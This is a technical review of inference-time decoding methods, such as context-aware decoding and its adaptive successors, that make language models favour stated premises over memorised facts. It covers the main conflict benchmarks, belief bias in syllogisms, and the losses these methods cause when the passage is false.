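# Inference-time interventions that make language models follow stated premises over memorized facts

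## What happens when a prompt contradicts what a language model remembers?

Language models answer questions from two sources. One is parametric knowledge, or memory, which consists of facts stored during training in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. The other is the context, which is the text in the prompt. The two usually agree. When they support different answers, researchers call it a knowledge conflict.

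The best-known small example comes from a study of world capitals by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). Their prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. A model can follow the context and answer "London", or answer "Warsaw" from memory. The researchers point out that such a prompt doesn't make clear which answer the user wants.

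Whether a model should follow the prompt or its memory depends on the situation. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the football world champions. That fact went out of date when Spain won the 2026 final, so a prompt with the new result should override it. But a prompt can also contain false information planted by an attacker, in which case the model's memory is safer to follow. Inference-time interventions change a model's computation while it runs, without retraining it. Those that make the model favour the prompt help when its memory is out of date, but they also make planted information more dangerous.

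Without intervention, models differ widely in whether they follow the prompt or the facts they memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the capitals prompt on 31 models from four families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to give the memorised capital more often. Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Rephrasing the question could change the share of memorised answers by 80 points or more. Adding roughly a hundred words of filler about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it in some Ministral-3 models, by as much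 as 38.8 points.

The usual measure in this field is the context-following rate, the share of conflict questions on which a model gives the context's answer. Results like these suggest that a rate measured with one prompt format may not hold for another. Interpreting the rate also requires checking that the model knew the fact in the first place. The smaller Pythia models and the GPT-2 models recalled none of the book authors in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they were not overriding a memorized fact.

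### How a transformer arrives at its next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. If the logit of "London" is one unit above that of "Warsaw", then "London" is about 2.7 times as likely; with a lead of three units it is about 20 times as likely. A fairly small push on the logits can therefore reverse an answer.

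Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design made of stacked layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector in two steps. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, set them out compactly. With h for the vector at position i:

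h′ = h + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention step is the only one that moves information between positions. It has many attention heads working in parallel, and each assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. This is how "London", early in the prompt, can reach the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward step works on each position separately, and there is good evidence that it holds much of a model's factual knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) inserted a false fact into GPT-2 XL by rewriting the weights of a single feed-forward layer. The edited model then preferred the false fact to the true one on 96% of rephrased prompts. But attention heads also take part in recall. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads extracted a stored fact from the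 position of its subject, here "Poland", so both the prompt's answer and the memorized one may arrive through heads.

After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the current position into logits. Researchers can also apply that matrix to the vector at an earlier layer to see which answer has the higher logit there. Fouilhé and colleagues did this across their model families and found that the memorised and contextual answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

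This structure allows intervention in three places: the outputs, after the model computes its logits and before it picks a token; individual attention heads; and the activations, which are the vectors in the residual stream. All three require access to either the full output probabilities or the model's internals, and commercial services seldom give such access. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and mostly from those with about 1 to 30 billion parameters.

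### The conflict test sets

Five test sets recur in this work, and their makers had quite different aims.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced NQ-Swap in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, where they also formally defined knowledge conflict. They started with Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages that answer them, and replaced each occurrence of the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a person for a person or a place for a place. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in World War I, and in the altered passage the country declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The answer according to the passage is "Taiwan", but the model they tested answered "Germany".

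The swaps made some passages worse. In a sample the researchers graded themselves, 84% of the swapped passages were fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and a human reader picked out the intended answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91%. Even a careful reader would therefore score below 100% on context-following. Longpre and colleagues also introduced a second measure, the memorisation ratio o / (o + s), where o is the share of original answers and s the share of substituted ones. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, which were common, so it can fall when the model replaces the memorised answer with an unrelated error, even if it follows the context no more often.

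MemoTrap first appeared in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models tend to do worse. A typical item instructs the model to write a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", whose memorised ending is "fonder". The instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase rather than a fact. Most of the model series in the study did steadily worse on the task as they grew. The task description acknowledges a flaw in the scoring, which would count a model as failing if it wrote "fonder" on the way to a longer sentence that does end in "heavy".

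The same 2022 study that located facts in feed-forward layers produced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The researchers chose false statements to which models had given low scores, to make a hard test for methods that edit a model's weights. Researchers who study conflicts between prompts and memorized facts have since used the set in their own tests.

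Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) created MacNoise in *Why So Gullible?* because they wanted models to resist false documents. They thought simple name swaps read too unnaturally for a realistic test, so they had GPT-4 write the contradictory documents. They counted following the context as a failure, whereas studies of context-following count it as a success.

The dataset later named ParaConflict comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). It covers six kinds of fact: capitals, athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, company headquarters and company founders. Each fact comes in three versions, with no conflict, with a one-sentence false statement, or with a fluent false paragraph. For example, one false statement is that Michael Jordan plays football, and the matching paragraph praises his football career. Models are more likely to follow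 the paragraph than the single sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the paragraph raised the probability of the context's answer in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 0.19.

How often a model follows the prompt over its memory depends heavily on the test set. Lou and colleagues report that unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the context's answer, without the memorized one, on 81% of ParaConflict items, 60% of CounterFact, 49% of NQ-Swap, 30% of MemoTrap and 27% of MacNoise. An intervention has far more room to raise the rate on MacNoise than on ParaConflict, so raw gains on different sets are hard to compare.

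### Belief bias

None of these sets asks whether an argument is any good. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and validity does not depend on whether the premises or the conclusion are true in fact. Belief bias, also known as the content effect, is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows by how believable it is. The classic test material is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, reproduce a set of examples that covers the four combinations:

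| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The argument about whales is valid although its conclusion is false. The one about roses has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, since things other than flowers also need water. People find such cases hard. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

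Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether models do the same. They wrote new problems, so that none could have appeared in the models' training data, and gave them to both people and models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. They varied the content of each problem while keeping its logical form. The content agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it (or, in the card puzzle described below, was arbitrary), or consisted of nonsense words.

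The effect of content depended on the task. The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with one of two options, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy for people or any model. Content had a clear effect on people and every model when they judged syllogisms. They were more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion, and their main error was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was true in real life. The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which of four cards to turn over to check an if–then rule. People and models did better when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it linked arbitrary properties, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models.

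More recently, Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, comparing accuracy when validity and believability agree with accuracy when they conflict. Twelve of the models did worse when the two conflict, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. In the strongest models the gap was small, at 1.4 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. It was 31.6 points for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 for its Llama 3.2 3B.

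The large gaps are less clear evidence of belief bias than they seem. The dataset groups nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones, and its published totals imply an uneven mix of valid and invalid arguments. Where logic and belief conflict, 58 arguments are valid and 20 are invalid; where they agree, 18 are valid and 64 are invalid. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 26% on the conflicting items and 78% on the agreeing ones, a gap of 52 points that has nothing to do with believability. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognising only 16.2% of the valid arguments, which probably explains most of its gap.

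Discrimination is how well a model separates valid from invalid arguments, whereas response bias is its overall readiness to give one answer, such as "valid", regardless of the argument. A 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, used a separate measure for each kind of distortion. One compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility, and the other compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity. The organisers wrote that none of the methods researchers had tried, including steering, yet solved the problem fully. Asking a model to reason step by step is not a dependable remedy. In tests reported in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the written reasoning often ended up justifying the believable answer.

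### Repeating, reasoning and judging

Belief bias resembles a knowledge conflict because in both cases memorized facts interfere with how the model uses the prompt. But repeating a premise, reasoning from it and judging whether an argument is valid are different skills, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

In the Polish example, a model can answer "London" just by copying a word from the prompt. If the prompt adds that Anna lives in the Polish capital and asks which river runs through her city, the model has to reason from the premise, taking London from the context and the Thames from memory. An intervention that suppressed memory altogether would do harm here. If the premises are instead that the capital of Poland is London and that Anna lives in Poland, someone who accepts both should still reject the conclusion that Anna lives in London, since she could live anywhere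 in Poland. Making a model follow the words of the prompt more closely does not help it judge whether a conclusion follows, and might make its judgement worse.

Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues give some support to this separation. The same models that reasoned almost flawlessly from absurd premises about puddles and seas were swayed by content when they judged syllogisms. Some forms of reasoning from premises are also harder. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for conclusions that later information can overturn, GPT-5.1 almost never withdrew a conclusion when a new premise weakened it, getting only 3.5% of such cases right.

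Four of the five conflict sets test whether a model repeats what the context supplies, and the fifth, MemoTrap, tests whether it follows an instruction. A model could score higher on any of them without getting better at reasoning from premises or judging arguments.

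## How does contrasting outputs with and without the context favour the context?

Most interventions on a model's outputs run the model once with the context in the prompt and once without it. The run without the context gives the answer from memory, so the difference between the two outputs is what the context contributed. Amplifying that difference pushes the answer towards the context.

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), the standard version of this method. Its opening example is a question about how many football World Cups Argentina had won. The prompt included a document listing wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but Meta's LLaMA model answered "Two", partly because its training data were out of date.

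### From mutual information to a difference of logits

Let c be the context, x the question and y a candidate for the next token. (The part of the answer already written belongs in both prompts and is left out here.) The pointwise mutual information between the context and the token is

PMI(y; c | x) = log [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]

It is positive when the context makes the token more likely, negative when the context makes it less likely, and zero when the context makes no difference. CAD takes the ordinary probability and multiplies it by the ratio inside the logarithm, raised to a power α that sets the strength of the adjustment:

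p_CAD(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) · [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]^α

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

log p_CAD(y) = (1 + α) · log p(y | c, x) − α · log p(y | x) + constant

A log probability is just a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token. Since only differences between logits matter, logits can stand in for the log probabilities, which gives the final form:

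p_CAD = softmax[ (1 + α) · logit with context − α · logit without context ]

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Some made-up numbers for the Argentina question, with only two candidate tokens, show how a larger α can reverse an answer:

| | Logit of "two" | Logit of "three" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| With the document | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
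| CAD, α = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.0 = 3.0 | 0.88 |

The document cuts the lead of "two" over "three" from 3.0 to 0.5. This swing of 2.5 is not quite enough to change the answer. CAD adds α times the same swing again, so any α above 0.2 puts "three" ahead. If the document had not changed the logits, no value of α would have helped.

CAD builds on *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which scored each token by its log probability under a strong "expert" model minus its log probability under a weak "amateur" model. This favours tokens that are likely under the expert but unlikely under the amateur. In CAD, the expert is the model given the document, and the amateur is the same model without it. Shi and colleagues point out that image generators use the same formula to make a picture match its caption more closely.

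The older method considered only tokens to which the expert gave a sufficiently high probability, a filter that the CAD formula leaves out. Without it, the subtraction can promote nonsense. Suppose the Argentina example had a third token with a logit of −4 with the document and −12 without it. Ordinary decoding would almost never choose this token, but CAD at α = 1 gives it a logit of 4.0, which is higher than the logit for "three".

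### The 2023 results

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from four families. For knowledge conflicts, they set α to 1 and counted exact matches with the expected answer. MemoTrap has no documents, so they treated the instruction ("Write a quote that ends in the word 'early'") as the context. The run without context contained only the opening "Better late than", whose memorised ending is "never". The table gives exact-match percentages, first under ordinary decoding and then under CAD. The last column is for Natural Questions with its passages unaltered.

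| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| OPT-13B | 18.8 → 36.9 | 32.5 → 44.5 | 29.2 → 32.2 |
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 71.4 → 73.3 | 69.2 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 80.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap nearly quadrupled with CAD, but probably not all of that gain came from overriding memory. CAD also added ten points on the unaltered passages, which contained no planted contradictions. These early models had no instruction tuning and often failed to use the passage at all, so CAD may have helped partly by making them use it. FLAN-T5, which was instruction-tuned, already followed the passages and gained little. Its score fell slightly on Natural Questions, which had been part of its tuning data. Tests by Lou and colleagues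 showed that later models also start from a much higher baseline than LLaMA-30B did.

Shi and colleagues also ran CAD on seven sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They report that the gains on both conflict sets grew with model size, and suggest that larger models rely more on memorized facts and so have more to gain. However, the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 18.1 points to 14.3 between the two largest OPT models.

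### Setting the strength token by token

CAD uses the same contrast strength, α, for every token of every answer. This works poorly in real use because most prompts contain no conflict between the context and the model's memory, and CAD can lose accuracy when the context is wrong or the model already follows it. Later methods therefore adjust the strength at each step, based on an estimate of how far the context and memory disagree.

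Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that these methods share one form. Writing p_ctx for the distribution with the context and p_mem for the one without, each method chooses tokens from

q(y) ∝ p_ctx(y)^τ · p_mem(y)^(1−τ)

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the context in the prompt. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two distributions, while values above 1 penalise tokens that are likely from memory alone. CAD corresponds to τ = 1 + α, and the methods below differ in how they choose τ.

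**AdaCAD.** Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, kept the CAD formula but replaced the fixed α with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, recalculated at every token. With M as the average of p_ctx and p_mem, the rule is

α = ½ · KL(p_ctx ‖ M) + ½ · KL(p_mem ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) · log₂[ P(y) / M(y) ]

The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common, so AdaCAD never applies a stronger adjustment than CAD does at α = 1. The researchers tested whether the signal follows conflict by building NQ-Synth, a companion to NQ-Swap in which they rewrote each passage to agree with the model's own answer. The highest strength reached during an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth. The signal responds to conflict, but it stays well above zero when there is none. The researchers set a minimum strength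 of 0.3 for long answers, because the first few words tend to be generic whatever the document contains.

Across four models and six question-answering sets, AdaCAD averaged 14.2 points more than CAD and 2.4 more than ordinary decoding. The 14.2-point lead somewhat overstates AdaCAD's advantage, because the researchers ran CAD at α = 1, a setting suited to NQ-Swap, the only one of the six sets that consists of planted conflicts. When they tuned CAD's α separately for each of the other five sets, AdaCAD's lead on Llama-3-8B shrank to 3.4 points. On NQ-Swap, plain CAD beat AdaCAD by 11 to 16 points on all three Llama models.

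*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces **COIECD**, which sorts tokens into two groups rather than setting one strength for the whole vocabulary. It builds on the observation that natural text stays within a narrow band of entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, so a token outside the band may signal a conflict. For each token, the method calculates −log p_ctx(y), subtracts the entropy of p_mem, passes the results through a softmax, and sets an upper and a lower bound. At the paper's settings, tokens within the bounds keep their ordinary score (τ = 1) and tokens outside them get CAD's score with α = 1 (τ = 2).

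In COIECD's published rule, the entropy of p_mem is the same for every token at a given step, so it cancels in the softmax, and only p_ctx determines which tokens fall outside the bounds. Among the leading candidates, if a second token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability, COIECD applies the contrast to the tokens above that threshold. Otherwise, the top token keeps its ordinary score.

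This rule detects conflicts only when the competing answers have similar probabilities. If a model that has read "the capital of Poland is London" still gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1, COIECD finds no conflict. That probably explains its small effect on NQ-Swap in the AdaCAD experiments, where it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 47.8% to 51.2% while CAD reached 77.9%. Yuan and colleagues' own tests used another set of swapped passages from Longpre and colleagues, on which COIECD raised LLaMA-2-13B's score from 61.7% to 68.3%, just behind CAD at 68.8%. COIECD did slightly better than CAD on unaltered Natural Questions.

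**CoCoA.** Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combined three signals. The first is a Rényi divergence D, which is another measure of the distance between p_mem and p_ctx, chosen here because it is more sensitive to unlikely tokens. The second is the entropy gap ΔH, or how much more certain the model becomes when it has the context. The third is the margin m between the probabilities of the two leading tokens in p_ctx. With σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and with their chosen settings, the published rule is

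s = σ(D + ΔH)

τ = σ( 5 · log m + log[(1 − s) / s] )

They report large gains. On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-70B, CoCoA scored 88.3%, against 70.1% for AdaCAD and 55.7% for ordinary decoding.

It is hard to credit the three signals with these results. According to the text, a high conflict score s moves τ towards 1, but in the printed formula a higher s lowers τ. The formula also cannot produce a τ above 1, so it can never favour the context more than ordinary decoding does. Jiang and colleagues found a different rule in the public code, which adds a contrast term and fixes the mixing weight at 0.5. This makes τ a constant 1.5, equivalent to CAD with α = 0.5. They also ran CoCoA on four models, and on each model its average score over five benchmarks was lower than that of ordinary decoding.

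The two-token Argentina example shows how differently the rules behave when given the same pair of distributions:

| Method | τ | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0.38 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| AdaCAD | 1.13 | 0.46 |
| COIECD | 2 | 0.88 |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 0.68 |

"Three" becomes more probable than "two" only when τ is above 1.2. AdaCAD shifts probability towards "three", but not enough, because the divergence between the two distributions is only 0.13. COIECD applies the full contrast because "three" has more than a quarter of the probability of "two".

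*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention weights. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model decodes normally. Otherwise, the method applies a contrast that is meant to weaken as the model attends more to the context. However, the attention score that sets the contrast's strength, as printed in the paper, measures the share of attention on the answer written so far. With Llama-3-8B, the method scored 65.3% on NQ-Swap, against 58.3% for AdaCAD and 56.0% for CAD.

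Ranking methods by scores from different papers is unreliable. CAD with Llama-3-8B scored 56.0% on NQ-Swap in these tests and 77.9% in the AdaCAD experiments, although ordinary decoding scored about 47% in both. Prompts, scoring and the sample of questions can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

### Taking the contrast from smaller models

The contrast need not come from the model that is answering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, had found that CAD and COIECD helped a small model a good deal but hardly helped a large one. Their method, CSKS, fine-tunes two small models as proxies, one to follow the context and the other to answer from memory. All three models receive the full prompt, and CSKS adds the difference between the proxies' scores to those of the large model:

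softmax[ D_L + α · (D_P − D_N) ]

D_L denotes the large model's scores, D_P those of the proxy that follows the context, and D_N those of the proxy that relies on memory. CSKS leaves the large model's weights unchanged but requires training the proxies. A negative α makes the large model rely more on memory.

The tests of CSKS used questions with two options, the context's answer and the memorised one. The sensitivity score, out of 100, gives more credit for following the context on harder conflicts, such as those about well-known subjects. On questions drawn from the MuSiQue dataset, CSKS raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 38.1 to 66.7 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 42.6 to 89.3. CAD raised the Qwen model's score to 67.7 but slightly lowered the Llama model's, to 37.0. Simple prompting did better than CAD on the Llama model, at 53.1.

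Proxies with 3 billion parameters steered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model about as well as proxies with 7 billion. At the strong setting of α = 2, however, Qwen's average on a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.5% to 83.1%. CSKS can also work with less access to the model than CAD usually needs. OpenAI provided the probabilities of only GPT-3.5-Turbo's five most likely tokens, but reweighting those five raised the model's score from 51.2 to 93.5.

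### The cost of a second run

CAD and its successors need a second forward pass through the whole network for every token they produce. Yuan and colleagues put the computation at double that of ordinary decoding. Running the two passes in parallel on separate processors can reduce the delay, but it takes more hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B on two graphics processors and measured an average of 1.23 seconds for CAD, 1.24 for AdaCAD and 1.63 for CoCoA. CSKS needs two extra passes, though through models about a tenth the size of the main one.

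Whoever runs CAD must also know which part of the prompt is the context, so they can remove it for the second run. This is easy when the context is a retrieved document or a single false statement about Poland, but harder when the premises are scattered through a long conversation or the question makes no sense without them.

### What success implies about the model

CAD draws on nothing but the model's own two output distributions, so its successes reveal something about the model. Let L_ctx be the lead of the context's answer over the memorised one, in logits, when the model has the context, and L_mem the same lead when it does not. Both are negative when memory is winning. Under CAD the lead becomes

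L_ctx + α · (L_ctx − L_mem)

If L_ctx is negative, CAD can make the context's answer overtake the memorised one only if the context had already raised its answer relative to the memorised one. So whenever CAD changes a memorised answer to the context's answer, information from the premise had already reached the final logits, but memory outweighed it.

The strength of contrast needed to produce the context's answer roughly indicates how far behind that answer was under ordinary decoding. In the AdaCAD experiments, Llama-3-70B gave the context's answer on 51.6% of a sample from NQ-Swap under ordinary decoding, 62.8% under AdaCAD and 79.6% under CAD at α = 1. So AdaCAD's moderate contrast was enough on some questions, but a larger number needed CAD's full contrast.

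This is still a modest kind of representation, since copying a word from the prompt would be enough to produce it.

The inference also does not cover the questions on which CAD fails. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the two-option questions, the context may have barely changed the logits, or it may have changed them too little for the chosen α to switch the answer. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. CSKS did succeed on the same questions, but its adjustment came from other models, so its success does not show how the context affected the large model. Size alone does not explain the failure, since on NQ-Swap CAD raised the score of the base version of Llama-3-70B by 25.6 points and that of the Instruct version by 7.2.

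## What happens to these decoding methods when the context is wrong?

Context-aware decoding (CAD) and its successors amplify whatever the context adds to a model's output, including falsehoods if the context is a false document. Shi and colleagues could not have seen this harm in their tests of CAD, because they counted following the document or instruction as success. Jiang and colleagues showed that these methods share one formula, used it to work out when each method favours the wrong source, and then built a benchmark to measure the harm.

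### The reversal threshold

They call the formula the power family:

q(y) ∝ p_mem(y)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(y)^τ

They call settings of τ from 0 to 1 interpolation, and settings above 1 extrapolation.

Jiang and colleagues prove that each range solves a simple optimisation problem. Interpolation gives the distribution closest to p_mem among all those within a set KL divergence of p_ctx. Extrapolation minimises KL(q ‖ p_ctx) − η · KL(q ‖ p_mem), with τ = 1/(1 − η), which favours distributions close to p_ctx and far from p_mem. CAD at its usual strength (α = 1, so τ = 2) corresponds to η = ½.

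For two rival tokens the formula reduces to a straight line. With L_mem and L_ctx again for the lead of the context's answer without and with the context, the lead at a given τ is

(1 − τ) · L_mem + τ · L_ctx

and it crosses zero at the reversal threshold

τ* = L_mem / (L_mem − L_ctx)

Suppose a passage says that the capital of France is Lyon. From memory alone, the model scores "Paris" 4 logits above "Lyon", and with the passage it scores "Lyon" 4 logits above "Paris" (these numbers are invented), so τ* is 0.5. Ordinary decoding, at τ = 1, already produces "Lyon", and CAD increases its lead from 4 logits to 12. Jiang and colleagues tested this question, and their models answered "Paris" from memory. With the passage, they answered "Lyon" under ordinary decoding and all four contrastive methods.

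The threshold lies between 0 and 1 whenever memory and an ordinary reading of the passage give different answers, whether the passage is false, as here, or corrects a false memory. In both cases, a τ above the threshold picks the passage's answer, so no fixed τ can be right in both.

### TriState-Bench

The benchmark, TriState-Bench, draws on 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three phrasings of a question, a passage containing the right answer, and a corrupted passage with a wrong answer of the same type.

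Whether a passage conflicts with memory depends on the model, so the researchers first tested each model without a passage. It answered all three phrasings of each question, once by ordinary decoding and several times by random sampling. They counted its memory of a fact as right only if ordinary decoding answered all three phrasings correctly and enough of the samples agreed, and as wrong only if ordinary decoding missed all three and few samples were correct. They discarded the remaining facts. They then tested each model on 400 questions in each of three states: correction (memory wrong, passage right), resistance (memory right, passage wrong) and agreement (both right).

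These are the exact-match percentages on the resistance questions:

| Model | No passage | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.50 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

COIECD and CoCoA, the other two contrastive methods, scored below 2% on every model. But the false passage itself caused most of the drop. Adding it to the prompt was enough to lower Llama-3-8B's score from 91.5% to 4.5%, so CAD could lower it by at most another 4.5 points.

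It is also debatable whether a low score here is a failure. The prompt told the models to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that answered "Lyon" was following instructions. That answer would count as correct on NQ-Swap. Anyone who wants a model to reason from a stated premise would want a resistance score near zero. The score matters when the user wants the truth and does not know whether the document is accurate.

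The effect of τ is easiest to follow on a single model. For Llama-3-8B, the exact-match percentages were:

| τ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory only) | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| 0.25 | 10.50 | 71.00 | 92.50 |
| 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
| 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 33.00 | 1.00 | 30.50 |
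| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |

Raising τ from 0 to 0.75 improves correction by roughly as much as it reduces resistance, so the best setting depends on how often the passages are right. For conflict questions like these alone, τ = 0.75 would beat τ = 0.25 if more than about 47% of the passages were right.

When τ is above 1, the model performs worse even when the passage is right. Performance also fell on standard question sets with unaltered passages. CAD cut Llama-3-8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions from 31.61% to 14.76%, and CoCoA cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, from 28.98% to 6.82%.

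### How extrapolation damages the text

Choosing the wrong source cannot explain the losses in the agreement column, where both sources support the right answer. Jiang and colleagues trace them to the way extrapolation acts on every token, including the special token that ends a reply. After each word the model in effect chooses between continuing and stopping. If D is the amount by which the passage raises the lead of continuing over stopping, then at a given τ the lead is

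lead with the passage + (τ − 1) · D

A passage that slightly favours continuing can, at τ = 2, keep the model writing long after it has answered.

When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2, it began copying the passage, including the estimate of how many pyramids Sudan has. Exact match counts such a reply as wrong even though it contains the right answer.

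Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon. It shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and its agreement score fell from 87% at τ = 0.75 to 36% at τ = 2. The researchers say that Qwen's memory gives stopping a high probability and that extrapolation amplifies it. Their formula implies the opposite, since above τ = 1 a high probability from memory lowers a token's score. Early stopping requires D to be negative, which means that stopping was more likely with the passage than without it.

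At high τ, Mistral-7B's output broke down into rows of underscores, scraps of website boilerplate and the bare word "Instructions:". These look like the nonsense tokens that the subtraction can promote, since CAD has no filter to exclude them.

A second measure, token-level F1, gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer, which helps separate badly formatted answers from useless ones. Under CAD, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.25% on agreement questions by exact match and 56.18% by F1, so many of the replies that failed exact match were partly right. Mistral-7B scored 25.00% by exact match and 27.51% by F1, so most of its failed replies shared almost no words with the right answer.

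Exact match can also mislead by rejecting correct answers for their wording. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B replied in full sentences and scored 1.25% on TriState-Bench under ordinary decoding.

### Why CAD gained in 2023 and lost in 2026

Shi and colleagues reported that CAD nearly quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap, while Jiang and colleagues reported losses almost everywhere. These results are compatible, largely because the questions have different reversal thresholds.

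The theory behind TriState-Bench predicts that models already favor the passage's answer over the memorized one on correction questions under ordinary decoding (τ = 1). The results mostly support this, since three of the four models answered 86% to 91% of these questions correctly. Llama-3-8B answered only 59.5% correctly, but its score rose when τ was lowered to 0.75, which gives memory more weight. That change should have lowered the score if the model had been favoring memory over the passage, so many of its failures were probably formatting problems. CAD had little to correct on these questions, and its side effects mostly determined the scores.

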